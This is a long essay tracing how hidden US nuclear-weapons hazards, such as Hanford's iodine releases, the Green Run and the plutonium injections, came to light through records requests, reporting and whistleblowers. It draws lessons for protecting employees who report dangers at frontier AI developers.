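# How concealed nuclear hazards became public, and what this suggests for whistleblower protection at AI developers

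## What was hidden, who hid it and why

The United States began building nuclear weapons during the Second World War and made tens of thousands of warheads over the next five decades. The plants that produced them had accidents, exposed workers to radioactive material and released it into air, soil and rivers. Doctors working for the government injected some patients with radioactive substances to see how the body handled them. The agencies and companies responsible kept much of this from the public, in some cases for more than forty years. The information came out piecemeal, through records requests, newspaper stories, workers who spoke up, hearings, lawsuits and, after the Cold War, the opening of government archives.

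Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) also hold evidence about hazards that outsiders cannot easily check. Legislators have begun to write protections for employees who report danger. Outsiders had the same difficulty with nuclear hazards for several decades, and that history can inform these protections.

### The weapons complex and its self-regulation

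The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred it to a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over on 1 January 1947. The Act also made the government "the exclusive owner of all facilities for the production of fissionable material" (quoted in Bowman 2019, *The Radioactive Dirt*). The AEC lasted until 1975, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has owned the weapons plants since 1977.

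DOE owned the weapons sites, but private contractors such as Westinghouse, Rockwell and General Electric operated most of them, under the direction of DOE field offices that answered to headquarters in Washington. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study for Congress, counted 14 facilities in 13 states, with more than 100,000 employees on 3,350 square miles of land. Three laboratories designed the weapons. Hanford, in Washington State, and Savannah River, in South Carolina, made plutonium and other nuclear materials; Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium "triggers"; and the Pantex plant in Texas assembled the warheads. News of a leak went from a worker to a supervisor, then to the contractor's managers, the field office and headquarters. Anyone along the way could stop it, and headquarters decided what to tell Congress and the public.

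No one outside the chain of command had a right to inspect DOE's contractor-run nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear plants, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulates ordinary workplaces. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), pointed out in the early 1980s that DOE's facilities were exempt from both. According to Resources' *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, officials had thought total self-regulation necessary because of the urgency and nature of the work. Courts began to limit it in the 1980s, notably in *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), after which the Environmental Protection Agency could enforce environmental law at the plants, but DOE continued to oversee its own nuclear safety.

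Keith Fultz's 1987 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations*, gives the clearest picture of how that worked in practice. Fultz, a GAO official, said his office had examined the safety analyses for eight operating facilities. DOE uses these documents to show that a plant's design and operation are safe. DOE's field offices did most of the reviews. DOE had never approved some of the reviews, and some barely compared the plant with its design criteria. GAO had asked for an outside reviewer at the most hazardous sites, but DOE replied in August 1986 that another layer of oversight "would not provide any additional assurances".

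Fultz had good evidence against that reply, because DOE had changed how it ran its reactors after inviting outsiders to review them. It shut down Hanford's N Reactor ahead of schedule for safety work after a panel of six consultants looked at it, and it cut the Savannah River reactors to about half power after the National Academy of Sciences questioned their emergency cooling.

Michael Lawrence, DOE's top official at Hanford, defended its oversight in 1986, arguing that his staff watched the contractors more closely than the NRC watched commercial reactors because they were on site every day. GAO had also acknowledged that DOE's record on injuries and radiation exposures had historically been good. But being on site helps only if the staff there want to find problems and report them, and a good record is hard to interpret when a site's operator and owner do most of the measuring.

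Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in September 1988. GAO's *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987) had said such a board should have clear authority to force DOE to comply, but the board makes recommendations. Ten years later, GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) described DOE as still relying on its own staff, with few exceptions, to keep its facilities safe.

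### Restricted Data and ordinary classification

Two legal systems with opposite defaults kept nuclear information secret. In ordinary classification, an official decides that releasing a document would harm national security and stamps it confidential, secret or top secret, in rising order. Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* traces these grades to an order that President Eisenhower issued in 1953. To read the document, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a reason to know its contents.

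Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material in them is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it, and stays secret until an official declassifies it. This information is called Restricted Data, and officials described it as "born secret". According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to have set up a programme of this kind. Because Restricted Data, unlike an ordinary document, is kept from the public unless somebody acts to release it, an official who does nothing runs no risk.

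Much information was out of reach without falling under either system. Until Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966, agencies had no general duty to hand over records to a citizen who asked. Officials could also ask each other to keep quiet. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general sent its School of Aviation Medicine some conclusions about the effects of radiation on the whole body, with a note that the information was not classified but "should not be given general publicity". President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, set up in 1994, later collected the letter. Its *ACHRE Report* is the fullest account of why officials kept such secrets.

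### Hidden from whom

The familiar form of concealment is hiding hazards from the public. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) reports that researchers who collected animal milk and human urine downwind of bomb tests told people they were doing "nutritional studies" when they were measuring fallout. Hanford's large releases of radioactive iodine were also hidden from the public until 1986.

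A contractor could also hide things from the agency that was supposed to oversee it. In 1986 Casey Ruud, an auditor for Rockwell at Hanford, twice called for the company to shut down its two plutonium plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety Breach Closes A-Plant at Hanford* reports that Rockwell kept his reports to itself, and that DOE learned their contents only after someone leaked them to the Seattle Times. That July, DOE had rated Rockwell's overall performance "very good". In a smaller episode in 1985, a Rockwell manager had a contamination warning sign taken down before the state governor toured the site, so that the governor would not learn of a spill the company had left for three months. Staff put the sign back after he had gone.

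The third possibility is that senior managers do not know. This is the hardest to prove, because managers who did know can claim they didn't. In 1950 an AEC official named Thompson denied in a letter that the agency was experimenting on people. When the letter surfaced in the 1990s, Moreno discussed it at the Advisory Committee's meeting, but could not tell whether Thompson had been misinformed or was covering up. The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Gov't Radiation* quotes him as saying, "We don't know who knew what." Reactor incidents at Savannah River, which reached Congress in 1988, raised the same doubt on a larger scale. DOE's structure made such ignorance likely. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety*, also from 1988, warned that no law protected the standing of the department's safety office, so DOE could move safety questions down to a level where top management would not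 see them.

Whom it is worth telling depends on who is hiding the hazard and from whom. A worker whose employer is deceiving the regulator can go to the regulator, and one whose chief executive has been kept in the dark can try telling the chief executive. If the regulator is part of the concealment, telling either of them won't help, and the worker has to find someone outside both the company and the regulator.

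### The motives

The most direct evidence of motive is a memo of 17 April 1947, headed "Medical Experiments on Humans", from Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC to H. A. Fidler, who dealt with declassification at Oak Ridge, the AEC's site in Tennessee. Haywood asked that the agency release no document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that staff classify such documents as secret. He did not mention an enemy, a weapon or national security. The Advisory Committee released the memo in 1994.

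Weeks before Haywood's instruction, in February 1947, an AEC declassification officer objected to releasing a report on the wartime plutonium injections because it might bring on a "devastating lawsuit", a phrase the Advisory Committee quotes in *The AEC's Reaction*. After the instruction took effect, officials disagreed about what it covered. Fidler noted in May that his section was applying it even to routine checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures, while a colleague, Colonel Cooney, thought it covered only material deliberately put into a human body. Until at least April 1949, medical papers went to the AEC's public relations and insurance staff before declassification, which suggests that liability was a concern in deciding what to release. The insurance staff did not always object. In February 1948 they thought one report might stir up "some claim consciousness" among former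 employees but could not say that publishing it would do the agency unjustified harm.

Officials also feared public alarm. In September 1947 Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed that medical research could go unclassified if, among other conditions, it would not cause "mass hysteria on the part of employees or the public". He also wanted documents about known public health hazards classified as confidential. Other officials tried to suppress a study that found the radiation limits for government employees too lax, because they foresaw "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees".

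In public, the AEC maintained that secrecy should go no further than national security required. The Advisory Committee repeatedly found that practice contradicted this, even after the rules changed. Early classification guides let officials protect the government's "prestige" as well as its security. From 1951, presidential orders allowed classification only for national security, yet in the early 1970s officials were reportedly still citing bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections.

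The Advisory Committee cautioned that some of the officials may have believed that a hostile public would endanger the weapons programme, and therefore the nation. On that view, public relations and national security were the same thing. The belief may well have been sincere, but it could justify hiding almost any embarrassing fact about a weapons plant, because almost any such fact could reduce support for the plant.

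Production targets were another motive, though the evidence for them is less direct. There is no memo comparable to Haywood's telling staff to hide a hazard so that a plant can meet its quota, only later testimony. James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy, told a Senate committee in 1989 that the department's environmental problems came from "a 40-year culture cloaked in secrecy" and dedicated to making weapons without much regard for the environment. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) reports that DOE officials also acknowledged that safety had at times taken second place to production. Lawrence, at Hanford, denied that DOE had pressed Rockwell to produce at the expense of safety, though he allowed that lower-level managers might care more about their quotas. His denial is compatible with the admissions, because a plant manager with a quota and no outside inspector does not need an order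 to keep a problem quiet.

This account rests on what officials wrote down and what survived. In *The Records of Our Past*, the Advisory Committee called the story it could piece together "often disturbingly fragmentary". The surviving papers are enough to prove that fear of lawsuits and bad publicity drove particular decisions, but not to estimate what share of all nuclear secrecy those fears account for.

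### The case for keeping some secrets

Protecting military secrets was also a real motive, and often a good one. A state that can build a thermonuclear warhead has strong reasons not to publish the design, because publication would save a rival years of work and could not be undone. The same applies to the amount of plutonium in the stockpile and to weaknesses in the weapons. The Advisory Committee, which had read many of the embarrassing memos, accepted that many of the cases it examined merited some secrecy. When DOE began opening its files in the 1990s, it said that much of what people were asking for had been sensitive during the Cold War.

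Some cases are awkward because information about the hazard could also reveal a military secret. A plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel gives off radioactive gases, and a competent foreign physicist who knew how much gas escaped could estimate how much plutonium the plant was making. An official who withheld release figures in 1950 could have had an honest reason, but that reason weakens with time. In November 1945, a committee under the physicist R. C. Tolman had already advised the Manhattan Project that disclosure served the nation's long-run interest, and by long run it meant years rather than decades. Protecting that secret also never justified withholding everything, because officials could have told families near a plant that their milk was contaminated, and what to do about it, without revealing the plant's output.

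Excessive secrecy also makes it harder to protect the information that needs protecting. William Florence, a retired classification expert from the Defense Department, estimated that only half of one per cent of the department's roughly 20 million classified documents needed to stay hidden. His figure is one man's judgement, but it suggests that far too much was classified. People who handle many trivial secrets get careless with the important ones, and the public stops believing that classified information needs to be secret. According to *Security Classification of Information*, needless secrecy about fallout from bomb tests probably contributed greatly to the AEC's loss of credibility.

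### Disclosure channels and how to judge them

A disclosure channel is a route by which hidden information reaches people who can act on it. Six mattered in the nuclear case: records requests under FOIA, investigative reporting, workers who reported hazards, congressional hearings and audits, lawsuits and criminal investigations, and archives the government opened voluntarily. These channels often worked together. A worker's leak could lead to a newspaper story, and the story to a hearing, so crediting the result to any one channel requires some care.

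Five measures make it possible to compare them.

- **Speed** is the disclosure lag, the time between a hazardous event and its becoming public. A lag of weeks may leave time to protect people; after forty years there is mostly compensation and history.
- **Depth** is how much comes out. A rumour of a leak has little depth, and a set of monitoring reports with dates and quantities has a great deal.
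- **Credibility** is whether people with the power to act believe the information, which depends on who supplies it and whether anyone can check it.
- **Official action** covers what the authorities then did, such as closing a plant, changing a law, prosecuting a company or paying the injured. Timing alone does not prove that the disclosure caused it.
- **Cost to the person who disclosed** includes dismissal, demotion, harassment, the loss of a security clearance, and prosecution. Where the cost is high, other people who know something may decide to keep it to themselves.

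## Records requests and the Hanford files

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which President Johnson signed on 4 July 1966, lets anyone request records from a US federal agency without giving a reason, and sue if the agency refuses. Officials need a legal ground to refuse, but they have often had one for nuclear records. The Act worked best when someone had already told the requester what to ask for. The 1986 release of Hanford documents, which exposed four decades of radioactive emissions, grew out of reporting that began with such a tip.

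### How a request works

The requester writes to the agency that holds the record and describes it well enough for an employee who knows the files to find it. The law requires the agency to make a reasonable effort to find the record, so even an honest search can miss it. The agency currently has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and 10 more in unusual circumstances, but agencies often miss the deadline.

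Officials then check the records they find against FOIA's nine exemptions, four of which matter most for nuclear records. Exemption 1 covers information classified under a presidential order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute makes secret, such as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, such as a memo advising the head of an agency on whether to shut a reactor. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, which can include what a contractor tells the government about a plant. Mulvey and Holzerland note in *Historical FOIA Litigation* that the Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in 2019. Agencies previously had to show that release would do the company substantial competitive harm, but now it is enough that the company normally keeps the information private and supplied it under an assurance of confidentiality.

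The officials black out the exempt passages and release the rest. A requester who thinks they withheld too much can appeal within the agency and then sue in a federal district court, where the agency must justify each refusal and the judge decides the matter afresh. The agency usually sends the judge a sworn statement describing the records and its reasons for withholding them. An unsatisfied judge can ask for the records and read them in private (*in camera* review). Until then, nobody outside the government has seen the withheld material.

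FOIA covers federal agencies, not private companies, so requesters may be unable to get a record held at a contractor-run plant unless the government owns it or has a copy. Casey Ruud's audits of Hanford's plutonium plants, for example, became public through a leak.

### EPA v. Mink and the 1974 amendments

In late July 1971 a Washington newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting advice about Cannikin, a five-megaton nuclear test planned for that autumn beneath Amchitka Island, Alaska. Two days later Patsy Mink, a congresswoman from Hawaii, asked him by telegram to release the recommendations. He refused, and she and 32 House colleagues sued under FOIA. The test went ahead on 6 November 1971, the day the U.S. Supreme Court declined to stop it in a separate case. The Court did not decide Mink's case, *EPA v. Mink*, until 1973, too late for even a victory to affect the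 test.

She lost on the main point. Nine documents were in dispute, and the government said that six of them were classified. A lower court had told the trial judge to read those six privately and decide whether any harmless parts could be released. The Supreme Court held that he could not, because Congress had exempted whatever the executive classified and had given judges no power to question the classification. The Court gave less protection to records of internal deliberation. Agencies generally had to release facts that they could separate from advice, and a judge could inspect the documents if the agency's explanation was inadequate.

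The case also showed how loosely officials classified documents. They had marked a letter from Russell Train, chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, as Top Secret, and the government conceded that the only reason was that the letter was going to be attached to a secret report. Justice Brennan, dissenting in part, pointed out that the presidential order then in force required a whole file to be classified at the level of its most secret document. Justice Stewart agreed with the result but blamed Congress for it. In his view, the Act gave no way to challenge a decision to classify a document, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt that decision might have been".

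Congress was already unhappy with how agencies were treating requesters. *Veto Battle 30 Years Ago Set Freedom of Information Norms* (Lopez, Blanton and colleagues, 2004) describes hearings at which witnesses complained of copying fees of up to a dollar a page. Some agencies mixed exempt papers with ordinary ones in the same folder and then declined to sort them. One requester asked an aviation official for the names of the 26 people who reported to him and was billed for the search.

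The 1974 amendments dealt with most of these problems. Requesters now only had to "reasonably describe" the records. Agencies had to answer within ten working days, decide appeals within twenty, and release any part of a record that they could reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Judges could read classified papers in private and award legal costs to a requester who substantially won. President Ford vetoed the bill on 17 October 1974, partly because he feared that judges might disclose military secrets. The House voted to override the veto by 371 to 31, and the Senate by 65 to 27.

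The Congressional Record makes clear that the bill's sponsors meant to undo *Mink*. An agency would now have to show that a record was "in fact, properly classified". But the sponsors also wanted judges to give substantial weight to the agency's view, and a judge with no training in weapons or intelligence has little basis for disagreeing. The change made less difference to Restricted Data. A judge can read the papers, but under Exemption 3 the judge decides only whether the Atomic Energy Act covers the information, not whether it should still be secret.

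### A tip about missing plutonium

In October 1983 DOE restarted PUREX, a Hanford plant that dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter at the Spokesman-Review in Spokane, about 120 miles away, had already written that government geologists thought Hanford was a poor place to bury nuclear waste.

In the Nuclear Museum's *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview*, recorded in 2019, Dorn Steele recalled that a woman telephoned her in 1984, said she was an engineer at PUREX, and warned that the plant was unsafe. Dorn Steele had no idea whether to believe her. She drove down and met the engineer in a motel room, where the engineer showed Dorn Steele her security clearance. The engineer said that about 40 kilograms of plutonium was missing from the plant's accounts, and that the reports to ask for were called "MUFs", for "materials unaccounted for".

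Dorn Steele filed her first FOIA request about the engineer's claim. According to her later article in The Spokesman-Review, *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*, the documents confirmed that the FBI had recently audited 40 kilograms of missing plutonium, enough for about half a dozen bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The plutonium might have been stolen, or it might have collected in the bends of pipes, where enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction. DOE eventually concluded that no one had stolen it, but Dorn Steele said the department never told her where it was.

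The story depended on both the tip and the records request. Dorn Steele would never have known to ask for a MUF report without the tip, and the paper could hardly have printed an anonymous engineer's word about missing bomb material without the report. The engineer still risked her clearance by talking, but she left it to DOE to release the proof instead of handing over the document herself.

The reporting brought pressure on the newspaper too. An FBI agent came to the newsroom to ask why Dorn Steele wanted to know about plutonium, and her editor told the agent he would find out when the story ran. Officials in the towns around Hanford called the paper unpatriotic. Later, as her coverage grew, people called her home and made threats against her to her two young daughters. But a month after the plutonium story, Hanford opened PUREX to reporters for the first time.

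### The farmers across the river

Around this time Dorn Steele met Tom Bailie, who farmed across the Columbia River from the site. He remarked that the only thing Hanford had ever done to his neighbours was kill a few sheep. Her editors were wary of building a story on one talkative farmer, so she looked for documents. Some that were already available described accidents that had affected his area, and these persuaded her editors to let her visit.

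Bailie spent a day and a half driving her round the farms. One couple had kept a map of neighbours who had died of cancer or had heart attacks. Several families described lambs born dead and deformed in the early 1960s, and recalled men in protective suits walking their fields with Geiger counters and never telling them why. A chemist who had worked for a local water district told her he had received confidential memos warning him not to drink from the river. He had kept quiet because he expected to lose his job if he spoke up.

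None of this could show that Hanford had made anybody ill, because a map of deaths drawn up by worried neighbours has no comparison group and cancer is common. When Dorn Steele raised the farmers' concerns with Don Elle, Hanford's top radiological safety officer, he told her that DOE had not done studies off the site because "we wouldn't expect to see anything". Her article on the farmers appeared on 28 July 1985 and popularised the word "downwinders" for people who lived in the path of the emissions.

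Elle's answer suggested the next request. Even if DOE had not studied the neighbours, it had measured what came out of its stacks and kept the measurements on file. In the autumn of 1985 the Spokesman-Review asked for the site's environmental monitoring reports back to the 1940s, as did the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, D.C., and the Hanford Education Action League (HEAL), a citizens' group in Spokane. Many of the reports were still classified.

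As Dorn Steele remembered it, the government objected that the reports might reveal the secret of the bomb, and the requesters replied that they wanted to know about emissions, not weapons. Emission figures can reveal a plant's output, but the oldest of these figures were 40 years old by then.

DOE may also have hesitated because it feared for weapons production. The introduction to Connor (1989), *Hot Water*, a HEAL report first published in 1986, traces a warning about the "effective curtailment" of production to a 1981 paper by a DOE analyst, A. T. Peaslee, on the effect of obeying health and environmental law. Dorn Steele's article instead attributes the phrase to a memo about disclosing mishaps by James Watkins, the energy secretary. Peaslee's paper is the likelier source, because the introduction gives its title and Watkins did not take office until 1989. If so, the warning was about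 complying with the law rather than disclosing mishaps. The paper does not show that DOE withheld the monitoring reports for that reason, though publishing them would make non-compliance harder to defend.

### The release of February 1986

DOE released the reports on 27 February 1986, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Lawyers say Hanford lawsuit is too late* and the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*. Dorn Steele's own article dates the release to March. The Spokesman-Review also reports that the contractors in the Hanford residents' lawsuit argued that the time limit for suing them began with the release.

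The sources disagree more widely about how much was released. The Arms Control Association article and Dorn Steele's both give 19,000 pages, though she remembered 15,000 in her interview a year earlier. The historian Michele Gerber estimated about 25,000 in another interview for the Nuclear Museum. University of Washington Libraries' *Hanford Litigation Office records* lists about 40,000 documents but gives no page count. The figure of 19,000 seems the safest because James Thomas, who wrote the Arms Control Association article and had worked on Hanford as an activist since 1984, describes a stack six feet high, about the height of 19,000 sheets of office paper. The larger numbers may include later batches.

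It is also unclear whether the requesters had to sue for this first release. In the interview, Dorn Steele spoke of going to court for it, but in her article she wrote that DOE agreed to it after a long internal debate and that the newspaper's lawyers fought later for the most sensitive papers. She thought that public pressure, after her own stories and the Seattle Times's reporting on safety at PUREX, had helped secure the release.

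Michael Lawrence, DOE's manager at Hanford, presented the documents at a crowded press conference. He told reporters that the site had run safely since 1970 and left the public to judge the earlier decades. Dorn Steele believed that headquarters had overruled Lawrence on the release. She had also heard second-hand that he expected the press to be too lazy to read so many documents.

Reporters and activists started reading the reports before they left the building. The largest releases had come from ordinary production, mostly before the plants had filters. Iodine-131, a radioactive gas, had drifted over pastures and passed through cows' milk into children's thyroid glands. The Spokesman-Review calculated from the reports that Hanford had released nearly a million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957. The National Park Service cites a later, lower estimate of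 739,000 curies for 1944 to 1972. By comparison, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released between 15 and 24 curies of iodine-131.

Hanford's managers could dispute a farmer's memories more easily than the records, which contained their own staff's measurements. These gave dates and quantities going back to the first months of production. The public did not see the records until 1986, 41 years after people had drunk the contaminated milk.

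The effects of releasing the files are harder to establish. Thomas credits the release with helping to start a wave of scrutiny, and says that within three years safety concerns had closed nearly every major US weapons plant. But he had campaigned against Hanford himself, and other events may have contributed to the closures. The Chernobyl reactor in Ukraine exploded two months after the files were released, and Hanford's N Reactor, which had a similar design, shut soon afterwards. The link to the health studies is clearer. In 1987 DOE commissioned a reconstruction of the doses people had received, and in 1990 it acknowledged that the emissions had been large enough to endanger them.

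### The Green Run

While the requesters were still in Richland, the town next to Hanford, Tim Connor of HEAL noticed a monitoring report from the end of 1949. It contained a map of a cloud of radioactive iodine that had reached Spokane. Dorn Steele published the story first. The event became known as the Green Run because the fuel was "green", meaning it had not cooled for long.

According to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. American officials assumed that the Soviets were in a hurry and were processing fuel soon after it left the reactor. To imitate this, on 2 December 1949 Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, and released the gas unfiltered. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity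 about every eight days, so fuel at 16 days holds several hundred times as much of it as the same fuel at 90.

According to the Park Service, scientists expected to release 4,000 curies and released about twice that. Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992) puts the total at 11,000. The plan called for dry, stable weather, but rain washed iodine down on Spokane and Walla Walla, and the wind shifted until the scientists lost track of the cloud. Plants at Kennewick, near the site, had 600 times the contamination that Hanford considered tolerable, and nobody warned the residents.

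The deliberate release made up less of Hanford's emissions than the routine releases of the 1940s, but it shocked readers because it was intentional. At a classified briefing for the region's members of Congress, Tom Foley, who represented Spokane, pressed for more information to be made public.

The rest took more than six years to come out. In May 1989 DOE gave HEAL most of the official report on the experiment, with important details removed. In 1991 the Air Force declassified further sections, one of which mentioned "previous tests" and cited another document. HEAL requested that document, and the Air Force released most of it in August 1992. It was an April 1949 study of flights that had tried to detect ordinary emissions from Hanford and from Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The aircraft had picked up little at Hanford because the plant had just installed filters, so the study recommended trying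 again with the filters disconnected. The Air Force still appeared to be withholding the names of the people who had directed the tests.

The same study revealed iodine releases at Oak Ridge, where scientists had been dissolving fuel after only five days of cooling. DOE's Oak Ridge office refused to distribute the study locally, even though Oak Ridge scientists had written it and anyone could read a copy in Washington State.

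Some of the explanation came from Carl Gamertsfelder, who had managed radiation control at Hanford in the 1940s, rather than from the files. Dorn Steele recalled that reporters at the Oregonian, in Portland, had tracked him down. He told them, and later her, that the experiment's purpose concerned the Soviet Union.

### What a request cannot reach

HEAL found the 1949 study because an earlier document cited it. Gerber, who wrote a history of Hanford, worked the same way. In Northwest News Network's *Daughters of Hanford* (2015), she describes reading reports full of code words she did not understand, then filing requests for whatever was in the footnotes, "because that was going to lead you down a trail". Without a tip or a footnote to start from, a requester has to guess the names of reports that officials never expected an outsider to see.

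FOIA can compel an agency to search its files, but it can't recover measurements that were never taken or records that no longer exist. Thomas says that Hanford's scientists avoided taking some samples because people might ask what they were for. When scientists later reconstructed the doses, they had too few measurements and had to estimate many values with computer models. Hanford also deliberately released iodine in December 1944 to test its instruments, and the detailed records of where it went have been lost or destroyed.

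The volume of paper was another obstacle. A 1994 working group report, quoted in the University of Washington's *Public workshops to help U.S. Department of Energy improve information access* (1997), gives DOE's estimate that 3.4 to 4.1 million pages about Hanford were still classified. The 19,000 pages of 1986 equal about half of one per cent of that number. Declassifying the remaining pages by the methods of the time could have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the official panel overseeing the dose study had to wait for records. When it held its last meeting in 1995, its chairwoman, Mary Lou Blazek, called the slow declassification "an ongoing battle", as Geranios reported in *Hanford Panel Frustrated By Slow Release Of Data*.

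Going to court does not always help, because judges tend to accept officials' claims about national security. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered ammunition stores that the Navy had built in Hawaii. The stores could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy would not say whether it meant to put any there. Local groups argued that it had to publish a study of the environmental risks, as federal law requires for major projects. That law, however, makes public disclosure subject to FOIA's exemptions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, whether nuclear weapons were at the site was classified and therefore exempt, so the Navy did not have to prepare the study.

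The decision came seven years after Congress had given judges the power to review whether records were properly classified. The Navy understandably did not want to tell an enemy where its warheads were. But its refusal to say also left people living near the storage sites unable to find out whether anyone had properly assessed the danger, because the Court held that it could not review whether the Navy had done so in secret.

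### Later requests: Goldsboro and St Louis

Records requests continued to uncover information after the Cold War, sometimes about events the public thought it already knew about. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers reported the crash at once, along with official assurances that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The following year the physicist Ralph Lapp claimed that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed, but he was an outsider and the government did not confirm his claim.

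Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, one of the design laboratories, reviewed Lapp's account of the 1961 accident in a secret memo in 1969. He corrected Lapp's count, finding that three of four safety devices had failed, and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under FOIA, and the Guardian published it in September 2013, 52 years after the accident. The memo settled a long argument because Jones was a government expert writing for colleagues and had no reason to exaggerate. Earlier FOIA requests had obtained CIA files on a 1957 explosion at a Soviet plutonium plant.

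The records from St Louis had a more practical effect. The company Mallinckrodt had processed uranium there for the first atomic bombs, and the waste contaminated a suburban creek. In July 2023 the Missouri Independent, the records organisation MuckRock and the Associated Press published an investigation based on government files that outside researchers had obtained through FOIA. The files showed that Mallinckrodt had known by 1949 that waste in decaying drums might leak into the creek, but had decided that moving it into new containers would be too dangerous for its workers.

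Later that month the Senate voted to extend the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which pays people made ill by bomb tests or uranium mining, to residents of the St Louis area. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who led the effort, cited the reporting. The files gave him dated evidence that people in charge had known of the risk. Congressional negotiators dropped the extension that December, and the whole programme lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and extended it to people who had lived near bomb-programme waste in parts of Missouri and three other states. The files were one cause among several, since residents had been campaigning for years before they appeared and passing the law took two more years of bargaining.

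### Requests at DOE today

In 2025 and 2026, a request to DOE follows much the same steps that Congress set in 1974. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, handles requests for its own records. A requester who is refused has 90 days to appeal to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, and can then go to court. Restricted Data is still exempt from release.

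Delay is a larger problem for most requesters. In August 2025 DOE announced in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, that it would close requests filed before October 2024 unless the requester wrote within about a month to say they were still interested. Closing abandoned requests is reasonable because it frees staff time for active ones, but people who ask for classified records often wait for years, and few of them read the Federal Register. HEAL was still receiving information about the Green Run in its seventh year, and under a rule like this DOE could have closed its request if it had missed one notice.

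## Investigative reporting and the plutonium injections

Records released under FOIA rarely identify the people a hazard affected, because officials black out names to protect privacy. Reporters do much of the work of finding those people and comparing what they remember with what officials wrote, as Karen Dorn Steele did with the farmers near Hanford. They also check official denials against documents and witnesses, and explain why technical records matter. A table of plutonium levels in urine means more to readers once they know that one of the patients was a railroad porter who thought doctors were treating his leg.

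Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the US bomb programme injected that porter and 17 other hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much the body retained. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome of the Albuquerque Tribune named five of the patients. Her series became national news three weeks later, although a newsletter had first reported the injections in 1976.

### From a footnote to Elmer Allen

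In 1987 Welsome was looking into dumps of radioactive animal carcasses at Kirtland Air Force Base in Albuquerque. Officials let her read old reports on animal experiments. She saw no story in them, but it was late on a Friday and she wanted to justify the trip, so she kept turning pages until she reached a footnote about 18 people injected with plutonium. She said in *Plutonium Files*, a Democracy Now! interview, that working as a financial reporter had taught her to read footnotes, because companies put their bad news there.

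According to High Country News' *Tiny reporter at a small paper writes a big story*, the reporter's city editor called the plutonium injections a great story but reminded her that the paper had hired her to cover neighbourhoods. She began her research in her own time, at the University of New Mexico's library. The scientific reports identified the patients only by codes such as CAL-3 and HP-9. She started a sheet of yellow paper for each code and wrote down whatever she could find about the patient, such as age, illness and date of injection.

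Records requests helped little at first. *Radiation Redux* (Puchalla, 1994) reports that Welsome's first FOIA request to DOE, in 1989, produced three thin documents, and that the Tribune's appeal failed. Welsome shelved the project and later left for a year's fellowship at Stanford.

When she reopened the folder in 1992, she noticed a line she had missed about contacting CAL-3's physician in Italy, Texas. Officials had whited out the names in the document but left the town in. She already knew that CAL-3 was a black man who would be about 80, and that surgeons had amputated his left leg. Italy is a small town south of Dallas, so she called its city hall and described him. A clerk told her she was looking for Elmer Allen, who had died the year before, and offered her his wife's number.

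Welsome told the family only that Allen might have been in a government-funded study, because she did not want to influence what they told her. She then flew to Texas on a ticket she bought with her own credit card (Krueger, 2008, *Eileen Welsome, Albuquerque Tribune made history with 'The Plutonium Experiment'*). With the consent of Allen's widow, she obtained his hospital records. Allen had injured his leg in a fall from a train, and doctors in San Francisco had diagnosed bone cancer. In July 1947 they injected plutonium into his calf, and three days later they amputated the leg.

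Allen had told a friend that the doctors "guinea-pigged" him, but people did not believe him. According to Welsome, the medical records show that his own doctor diagnosed him as a paranoid schizophrenic while arranging to send his tissue samples to government scientists.

After the Texas trip, the Tribune let Welsome work on the story almost full time. Its lawyers filed new FOIA requests, which DOE repeatedly delayed or refused. She found the other four families by talking to cemetery officials and following small clues, including a handwritten note among DOE's papers that read "Charlton – died 198?". The series ran for three days from 15 November 1993 and filled 44 pages.

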